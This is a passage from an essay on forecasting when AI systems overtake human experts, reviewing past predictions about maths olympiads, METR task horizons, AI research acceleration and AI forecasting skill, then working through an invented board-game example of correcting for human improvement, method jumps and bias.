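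A 2.3% forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens. But the tournament also asked about three other AI tests, including MATH. On average, the superforecasters had given the four results that occurred a 9.7% chance, and the specialists had given them 24.6%. The four results aren't independent, since the same improvements in language models helped with all of them. Still, both groups clearly tended to predict dates that were too late, the AI specialists less so than the superforecasters.

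Human performance affects this target a little, because the organisers set the cutoff for a gold medal each year so that about one contestant in twelve reaches it. In 2024 the cutoff was 29 points, and DeepMind's programs missed it by one point. But the cutoff changes mainly with the difficulty of the problems, and winning gold is well short of beating the best contestants, some of whom solved all six problems in 2025.

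People also expected too much to follow from a gold medal. In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether a program that could win one could do anything a person could. Sanderson answered that it would be one more benchmark. Patel later called that answer wise and correct in an interview titled *Grant Sanderson*. Many forecasters expected the medal later than it came, but some of them would have predicted general human-level ability too early if they had treated the medal as a sign of it.

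### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues have asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents.

If forecasts are unbiased, new evidence should move them later about as often as earlier. A long run of moves in one direction suggests people are reacting too slowly. Here, though, the date barely moved for six years, then jumped by thirteen years in the year after ChatGPT came out. A single jump could be a reasonable response to surprising news.

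The answers also depended heavily on wording. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do them all by 2116. A year earlier, the answer had been 2164. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job made up of those tasks, so respondents can't have had one settled date in mind. These dates are all in the future, so the forecasts can't be checked yet.

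Some individual milestones are easier to judge. In 2016 the typical researcher didn't expect programs to both think of and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until around 2060. By 2026 programs could certainly do the proving.

### Research mathematics in 2026

On October 6, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim from 2002 about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, even slightly beating the standard methods is as hard as solving the hardest problems in a large class called NP. On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which formulas a computer can evaluate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both results on his blog.

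The same month, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are spread out that had been open since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*.

Mathematicians hadn't expected this so soon. When Epoch AI interviewed several leading mathematicians in 2024, models still struggled with research problems. Terence Tao thought that translating ordinary arguments into a form computers can check might become useful for developing proofs in around five years, but it took about two. Early in 2026, Patel's interview *Terence Tao* had a section headed "Human-AI hybrids will dominate math for a lot longer". The Riemann proof, by a person and a model, is consistent with that prediction, but the proof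 of the Unique Games Conjecture is harder to reconcile with it.

Human mathematicians were also making progress, and allowing for that would have made the forecasts even later. One mathematician had worked for many years on a conjecture that Paul Erdős and two colleagues posed in 1966. GPT-5.4 Pro proved it in the spring of 2026, without the step from analysis to probability that all work on the subject had relied on since 1935.

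AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in other fields largely because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to a model's successful attempts, so it needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warned that progress in other work might not have sped up as much. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton imagined an AI that could settle in a couple of hours any question a human mathematician could have settled in ten years, while most jobs were still not automated. Such uneven progress now looks more likely than computers overtaking experts in all intellectual work at the same time.

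### Forecasting

Forecasting is itself a skill at which programs are catching up with experts. Researchers usually measure it with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.09. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and lower is better.

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced a program and claimed, prematurely, that it forecast better than experienced people. When other researchers tried it on new questions, it did worse than the combined forecasts of a human crowd.

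The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of language models and human forecasters in which lower scores are better. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute projected that if that trend continued, they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

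This projection assumes that human forecasters do not improve, because the superforecasters' score comes from questions they answered in 2024. Leaving out human improvement makes little difference here, although it is supposed to make forecasts too early. If superforecasters improved by 0.002 a year, the wait would grow from 15 months (0.020/0.016 years) to about 17 (0.020/0.014 years).

In 2026 the writer Scott Alexander published a rough comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. It uses a scale on which GPT-4 scores 0 and perfect foresight about 100:

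| Forecaster | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 0 |
| Best language model without extra software | 20 |
| Best AI forecasting system | 30 |
| Professional superforecasters | 35 |
| Best human team, in ideal conditions | 40–50 |

The best AI system came close to the professionals but hadn't matched them. The date projected from ForecastBench may still be about right, because the two comparisons use different questions and the projection's interval has more than a year left.

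Alexander's figures also give a rough estimate of human progress. He suggests a score of 35 would have seemed close to the limit in 2010. The best team, Samotsvety, has since reached 40 to 50, because more people took up forecasting and they developed better tools. That is a gain of at most about one point a year. AI went from 0 to 30 in about three years after GPT-4 came out, or about ten points a year. With a gap of 20 points, the crossover formula gives two years if people stop improving and about two years and three months if they don't. Alexander only roughly estimated some of the scores, so these results are only orders of magnitude.

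A limit on how well anyone can predict events could matter more than human progress, and Daniel Reeves argues that people may already be near it. A study he co-wrote in 2010 found that prediction markets, where people bet on events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film takings. If the limit is just above the human level, programs might match the best forecasters but never reliably beat them.

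Alexander replies that sport is a bad guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. In Reeves's data, the markets' Brier scores were only 0.04 better than the score for always answering 50%. On Metaculus, where most of the questions in the comparison are about world politics, the professionals' scores were 0.13 better than that baseline.

He then estimates how far AI could go by assuming that it will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before. AI would reach 56 if it gained as much as markets gained over simple models, and 65 if it gained as much as Samotsvety gained over the best forecasters of 2010. His highest estimate, 85, comes from chess, where programs can now match a leading player even after giving up a handicap worth about 2.4 pawns. Even a score of 85 would bring only a modest benefit. When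 a market gives a 50% chance to something that is going to happen, forecasters scoring 56, 65 and 85 would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%.

Alexander thinks AI is about 70% likely to go far beyond the best people. His argument shows that better performance than theirs is probably possible, but how much better depends on the choice of comparison.

### How long a task can AI complete?

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures many kinds of computer work on one scale. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant skills on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't mean the model can work alone for that long. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model usually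 finishes a task several times faster than a person.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had been doubling roughly every seven months. In *Advice for a (young) investigator*, from the MIT research centre CBMM, a speaker extended that trend and projected that the horizon would reach a full day's work by early 2027. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months.

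Going from 1 hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings. At the 2025 trend of seven months per doubling, that would have taken until December 2027, about 13 months later than it actually happened. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks. An earlier change of tasks alone shifted METR's estimate of the recent doubling time from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026).

Forecasts can also be too early if people treat METR's time horizon as a measure of ordinary work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful to METR's staff, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

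The gap looks larger inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for faulty or ambiguous requests. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

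Part of that gap exists because the two measures are based on different people's times. METR timed generally skilled people, and someone who already knows a project can be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave only about a threefold gap at OpenAI. But if the whole gap is real, it equals about five doublings of 3.6 months each. A forecaster who treated benchmark hours as working hours would then be about 18 months too early, or more if Naam is right that the horizon for real work is growing more slowly.

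One well-known scenario predicted some progress too early and some too late. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research within a few years. Naam calculates that it overestimated the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. But Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Kokotajlo's group thinks AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario.

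### The revisions of November 2026

The group's view rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI's own work accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. One sceptic, quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), said the report was "missing too much". Naam also cites two economists who think that higher spending explains much of the speed-up.

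METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, moved his forecast for when an AI will outperform human AI researchers from about 2030 to 2027. Tom Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

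Patel also changed his mind that month, and the speed of AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was at least most of a decade away. On November 13 he said that AI was "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" from matching the best AI researchers (quoted in Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). He now expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030.

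He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because much of it has checkable results. A researcher can measure, for example, how well a new model predicts text it hasn't seen. Better AI researchers would then produce AI that is better at everything else. The machine-learning researcher Cindy Wu objected that choosing what to measure is most of the difficulty, since a model can raise its score without gaining the ability it was supposed to measure. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), answered that past improvements of this kind carried over widely. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation. But he also pointed out that models can solve famous mathematical problems and still can't do his video editor's job. The same difference between a task and a job delayed what forecasters had predicted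 for radiologists.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave about a 20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He doubts that better AI researchers could produce a huge acceleration with a fixed amount of computing power.

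Erdil's date has moved earlier as well. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast in an episode whose title, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, suggests about 2055. One argument in the interview was that AI had gained a major new ability roughly once every three years and might need several more, such as staying coherent over very long tasks. If it needed five, the wait at that rate would be 15 years. The estimate depends heavily on the rate, which may have risen since.

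We can't yet say who is right. These forecasters now think their earlier dates were too late, but most of them were reacting to the same report, so their revisions don't all count as separate evidence. Naam, who doubts that AI will suddenly race ahead, acknowledged in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same. Erdil's prediction that AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam by the end of 2027 will be easy to check.

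### Did experts improve faster than forecasters expected?

The table compares how long forecasters allowed with how long the event took.

| Made | Forecast | Years allowed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton: programs read scans better than radiologists | 5, perhaps 10 | At least 9 |
| 2016 | Zimmer: most Lyft rides are driverless | 5 | More than 10 |
| 2016 | AI researchers: programs prove theorems for top journals | More than 40 | About 10, for the proofs |
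| 2021 | Hypermind: a model solves half of MATH | Almost 4 | Less than 1 |
| 2022 | Specialists: Olympiad gold medal | 8 | 3 |
| 2022 | Superforecasters: Olympiad gold medal | 13 | 3 |
| 2025 | METR's trend: 27-hour tasks | Almost 3 | Less than 2 |

Improvement by human experts can only delay the point when computers overtake them, so it can't explain any of the forecasts that were too late. Two forecasts were too early, and human improvement played no visible part in the error about driving and a small part in the one about radiology. As with the game forecasts, the famous cases may not be typical, and this section covers only two professions.

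People improved very quickly in one kind of research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement, or a halving about every five months. A program that could only match the May 2024 record would now be far behind. A forecast of when AI would beat the volunteers could have been much too early if it was based only on AI's progress.

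METR let six AI models try to beat the March 2026 training-speed record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The best two made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain, so with $10,000 they would have gained about 4%. Stronger models have come out since.

Experts can also improve by using AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which researchers had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. If experts may use AI, the best human performance therefore rises with each new model, and a program working alone will take longer to overtake it. In chess, the advantage of a player using a program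 over a program alone had almost disappeared by 2013, about eight years after programs overtook unaided players.

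## How can a forecaster correct for these errors?

A forecaster can correct for both errors by estimating separately how fast the machine and the best people are improving, then allowing for the possibility that a new method could surpass both trends. The first correction makes the predicted date later and the second makes it earlier, so making only one can make the forecast less accurate.

The steps below use one example, a board game that people have played for only a few years. A program is still behind the best players, and the forecaster wants to know when it will overtake them. All the numbers are invented.

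### Fix the event and the scale

A forecaster can start by writing down what would count as overtaking the experts and who will decide. Otherwise, they could treat the program's first win as proof that an early forecast was right, or dismiss a champion's clear defeat because the conditions were unusual. In the example, the program has to run on an ordinary computer and score at least 64% in a long match against each of the top three players, who get three months to practise against it first.

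A forecast about an AI test should also name the test's version and setup. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the records behind forecasts of advanced AI, found that new versions of tests didn't always keep the old scale and that testers changed their methods.

The forecaster can then rate the program and the players on a single scale where steady progress appears as a steady rise, such as Elo ratings. In the example, the program is 200 points below the best players and would need a lead of about 100 points to score 64% against them, so it has to gain about 300 points.

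Most work outside games has no such rating. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents a statistical method that places AI models on one scale even if they took different tests. This helps when an old test has become too easy to separate the best models. The forecaster still has to find out where human experts belong on the scale.

### Estimate both rates of improvement

The program in the example gains 60 points a year, a rate that takes several years of games to establish. If two evenly matched players play 100 games without draws, the rating difference calculated from the result has a standard error of about 35 points. Two such results a year apart would show a gain of 60 points, give or take about 50. If they were three years apart, the estimated yearly gain would be 60 points, give or take about 16.

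The players' rate of improvement is harder to measure. One method is to test each year's top players against an old, unchanged program, as Arimaa's matches against Bomb roughly did. Suppose the best players gained 40 points last year by this measure. If they continue at that rate, the gap closes by only 20 points a year, and the program needs 15 years to catch up rather than the five that a forecaster would predict by ignoring the players' progress.

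A forecaster should check how the program's gain of 60 was measured before subtracting the 40 for human progress. In the example, the program gained the 60 against an opponent that never changes, so the 40 still has to be subtracted. If it had gained the 60 against the best players of each year, subtracting the 40 would count human progress twice, which is an easy mistake to make with Sonas's figure, and the right answer would be five years.

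Two comparisons of AI and human forecasters differ in this way. ForecastBench compares new models with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those people worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, and that claims of "parity" with them rely on a fixed set of old answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but it is right that the human forecasts in the comparison don't change.

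The forecasting site Metaculus instead has professionals and programs answer the same new questions each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the score of a team of the ten best programs against the professionals, where zero is a tie:

| Season | Programs' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
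| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These gaps already include anything the professionals learned, so a forecaster should not subtract human progress from the trend. They also show how unreliable a short trend can be, since anyone who extended the first four results would have expected the programs to fall further behind. The difference in summer 2026 is far too small to show which side was better.

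### Adjust for surprise and for a young game

A forecaster should adjust a program's estimated strength downward if its wins came against unprepared opponents, because its novelty gave it an advantage. In the example, the 200-point deficit needs no such adjustment because it comes from games in which the players had already practised. For a first match, the forecaster can roughly estimate the adjustment by comparing the program's first games against each player with its later ones.

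The forecaster also needs to know how young the game is and how many people are working on each side. In a young game the best players can improve quickly, but they are unlikely to keep up that pace. *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) found this slowdown in speedrunning, where people try to finish video games as fast as possible. Improvements in the records followed a power law, with large early gains and smaller later ones.

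In the example, then, 15 more years of 40-point gains are unlikely. Suppose the players gain 40 points in the first year, then 30, 20 and 10, and then stop improving:

| Year | Players' gain | Program's gain | Gap at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 280 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 250 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | 210 |
| 4 | 10 | 60 | 160 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| 7 | 0 | 60 | Closed after 8 months |

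The crossover comes in year 7. If the players stop improving before the program catches up, there is a shortcut:

years = (gap + human gains still to come)/machine's yearly gain = (300 + 100)/60 ≈ 6.7

So it doesn't matter exactly when the players improve. The forecaster only has to estimate how many points they have left to gain.

Both rates depend on the number of people involved. If two programmers wrote the program and one leaves, the program's gain might fall to 30 points a year, and the wait would double to more than 13 years. If the game becomes popular, talented newcomers could add to future human gains.

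### Allow for a method jump

The forecast so far assumes that nobody finds a much better method. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that somebody does, and that the new method closes the remaining gap at once. Until the trend itself closes the gap, the chance that the crossover has happened by the end of year t is

1 − 0.85^t

or about 28% after two years and 56% after five. It reaches 50% after about 4.3 years.

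The median forecast is now earlier than the five-year forecast, which ignored human progress. If the 15% is right, a forecaster who corrected only for the players' progress would have wrongly moved the date later.

The next table shows which input matters most when each is changed on its own. The last column gives the time by which the crossover is at least 80% likely.

| Inputs | Years on trend alone | Median with jumps | 80% likely by |
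|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.7 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Players don't improve | 5 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Players gain 40 every year | 15 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| Program gains 30 a year | 13.3 | 4.3 | 9.9 |
| Jump chance 7.5% a year | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Jump chance 30% a year | 6.7 | 1.9 | 4.5 |

The median crossover date depends mostly on the chance of a jump. Doubling that chance brings the median forward by more than two years, while even large changes in the players' progress don't move it. The players' progress mainly affects how late the crossover could be. But if the chance of a jump is below about 10% a year, the median is the date on the trend, which depends on how fast the computers and the players are improving.

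The table leaves out the uncertainty in any real trend. A fuller forecast would give a range for each rate, and the chance of a crossover would then rise gradually around year 7.

### Compare the forecast with similar tasks

Since so much depends on the 15%, the forecaster should check how often such jumps have happened elsewhere. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked at 38 trends in technologies such as bridges, ships and explosives. On average, a trend had a large, clear jump, equal to at least a hundred years of earlier progress, about once in a thousand years. AI Impacts calls its figures a loose upper bound because it chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* counts big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, but that 24% is the share with a jump at some point in their history, not a yearly chance.

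Neither count is much use for the example, because AI Impacts ignored any jump worth less than ten years of progress. The program has a 300-point gap to close and gains 60 points a year, so a jump worth five years would be enough. AI Impacts found no jumps of ten years or more in chess ratings between 1984 and 2018.

Go is a closer comparison. Its programs had two major changes of method between 1987 and 2017, Monte Carlo tree search and AlphaGo's neural networks, but only the second closed the gap to the best players. One such jump in 30 years is a chance of about 3% a year. At that rate, the median in the example goes back to 6.7 years, with about a 20% chance that a jump comes first.

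So 15% is a bold choice. A forecaster might defend it by arguing that general-purpose AI models could now become good at a game even if nobody works on it. But one case is weak evidence, especially since we remember Go because computers improved at it suddenly.

A forecaster can start from what happened in similar cases, which is called reference class forecasting or taking the "outside view". This depends on choosing the right cases. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to cross the human range, which was a poor guide to Go. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “Outside View”* that people now use "outside view" for so many different things that they should drop the term and name the method they used. A forecaster who writes "one jump in 30 years of computer Go" instead of "the outside view says 3%" shows readers what they could dispute.

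### Record the forecast and score it

A single predicted date is hard to score, so the forecaster should write down the chance of a crossover by each of several dates. In the example, these could be 28% by the end of year 2 and 56% by the end of year 5. If the crossover comes in year 4, the Brier scores are 0.28² ≈ 0.08 for the first forecast and (0.56 − 1)² ≈ 0.19 for the second.

The record should also include both rates and the chance of a jump. Otherwise, if the date is wrong, nobody can tell whether the forecaster misjudged the program, the players or the chance of a new method.

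A forecaster can also learn from results before the crossover. In the example, the gap should be about 210 points after three years if there has been no jump. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends scoring forecasts of AI milestones six to 24 months away, because forecasters can't practise on the arrival of human-level AI. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the organisers of a yearly survey on test scores, company revenues and public opinion found it useful to record their own predictions in advance.

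### Does training help?

We know of no experiment that has tested this whole procedure on crossover dates. The best evidence for parts of it comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave randomly chosen participants up to an hour of training in starting from how often similar events happen, averaging several estimates and watching for overconfidence. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than those of untrained forecasters.

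In the fourth year, trained participants marked which principles they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison with similar cases were more accurate than others. This may be partly because better forecasters chose that method, or because participants used it on easier questions.

Better scores don't necessarily mean less bias. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) separated the tournament's errors into bias, which pushes forecasts consistently in one direction, and noise, which scatters them at random. In forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, less noise improved the trained individuals' expected Brier score by 6.2%, while less bias improved it by only 0.8%.

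Working in teams reduced bias more. This reduction in bias alone improved the expected score by 3.7% among untrained forecasters and 6.0% among trained ones, and teams also gained from less noise and better information. The project introduced both training and teams to reduce bias, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Secret Ingredients of Superforecasting*.

Reading about the tendency to predict dates that are too early may make a forecaster more consistent without making them less biased. Discussing the forecast with someone who expects a different date might help more, since the project told its teams to be open-minded and take opposing arguments seriously.

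The evidence is also limited to short forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains that the tournament's questions were generally about events more than a month but less than a year away. Most were about politics. A forecast of when computers will overtake human experts can cover ten years, and the forecaster may get only one result to learn from.

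### What went wrong in recent AI forecasts?

In a survey that began in late 2024, 421 people predicted AI results for the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
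| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two forecasts were almost exactly right, one was too high and three were too low. On Cybench, some respondents had based their forecasts on the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores. For revenue, the survey supplied an out-of-date starting figure. But even with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, the threefold growth that optimistic respondents assumed would have given only $19.2 billion.

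The scenario *AI 2027* also overestimated progress on SWE-Bench Verified. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

Extending the current trend gives a forecast that is hard to beat. In the 2022 tournament for superforecasters and specialists, 38 questions now have answers, covering climate technology, weapons and AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that individual participants did no better than a simple program that continued each trend, or one that predicted no change. Many of the questions were about slow changes or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited the simple programs. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than their individual forecasts,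 but there was still no evidence that it beat the program that continued each trend.

Forecasters then have to decide which trend to extend. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about METR's time horizon, measured here as the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon at that point was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours.

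An increase from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in about eight months is a doubling roughly every seven months. That matches METR's trend from early 2025, so many respondents may have extended that trend without realising that progress had sped up.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) describes making a similar mistake. AI progress had accelerated in 2024, but Todd wasn't sure whether this would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He says his forecasts improved once he noticed the error.

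Splitting the difference was reasonable at the time, since nobody could know that the faster trend would continue. But it left Todd with a single number that matched neither trend. It would have been better to record a probability for each, because he could then have shifted towards the faster one as results came in.

Scoring forecasts helps some people more than others. By the second year of Steinhardt's contest on AI tests, machine-learning researchers were better calibrated (their probabilities matched the results more closely). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

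### What if the correction goes too far?

Someone who learns about one bias may overcorrect for it. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes a 1994 review of studies that warned people about influences on their judgement. In some studies the warning removed the bias, in others people corrected too little, and in others they corrected too much. A forecaster who has just read about Arimaa might add several years to every predicted date, even in fields where experts are hardly improving.

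Forecasts don't all need correcting in the same direction. The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament overestimated green technology. Specialists expected equipment to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. In the Good Judgment Project, most groups overestimated the probability of change, which happened in only about 19% of cases.

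Correcting the inputs is therefore safer than moving the final date by a rule of thumb. A forecaster who measures the players' progress will barely change the date if they gain two points a year, but will change it a lot if they gain 40. In either case, the forecaster does not have to decide beforehand whether forecasts in general are too early or too late.

A forecaster with a scored record can also correct for a personal bias, but should usually move the date by less than the average past error, because part of that average is luck. If the true biases of forecasters have a standard deviation of B years around zero, and one person's errors on n past forecasts have a standard deviation of s, the best shift is

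average past error × B²/(B² + s²/n)

Suppose five past forecasts were on average two years too late, with B = 2 and s = 4. The best shift is 2 × 4/(4 + 16/5), or about 1.1 years earlier. With only one past forecast that was two years too late, the best shift would be 0.4 years earlier. The past forecasts have to be about similar tasks, or the formula will correct for a bias that doesn't apply to the new forecast.

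Sometimes a forecaster doesn't know whether to move a date earlier or later. If there is a 60% chance that a forecast is a year too early and a 40% chance that it is a year too late, the expected correction is only 0.2 years later. It makes more sense to leave the date almost unchanged and give a wider range.

The same approach works for the chance of a method jump. Suppose the forecaster in the example can't choose between 15% a year and the 3% suggested by Go, and thinks they are equally likely to be right. The chance of a crossover by the end of year 5 is 56% at the higher rate and 14% at the lower one, so the combined forecast is 35%. The median time to crossover is 6.7 years, the same as on the trend. Each year that passes without a jump should shift some weight from the 15% to the 3%.

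Asking more people helps only if they don't all make the same mistake. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and some more complex statistical methods also reduce bias. It would make sense to ask both programmers and players when computers will overtake human experts, because when their forecasts about games were wrong, programmers' were more often too early and players' more often too late.

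People may still have good reasons to prepare for an early date. A tournament organiser loses little by banning computers a year too soon, but may have to deal with cheating if the ban comes a year too late. The organiser can therefore act on a 20% chance of an early crossover without raising the estimate to 50%.
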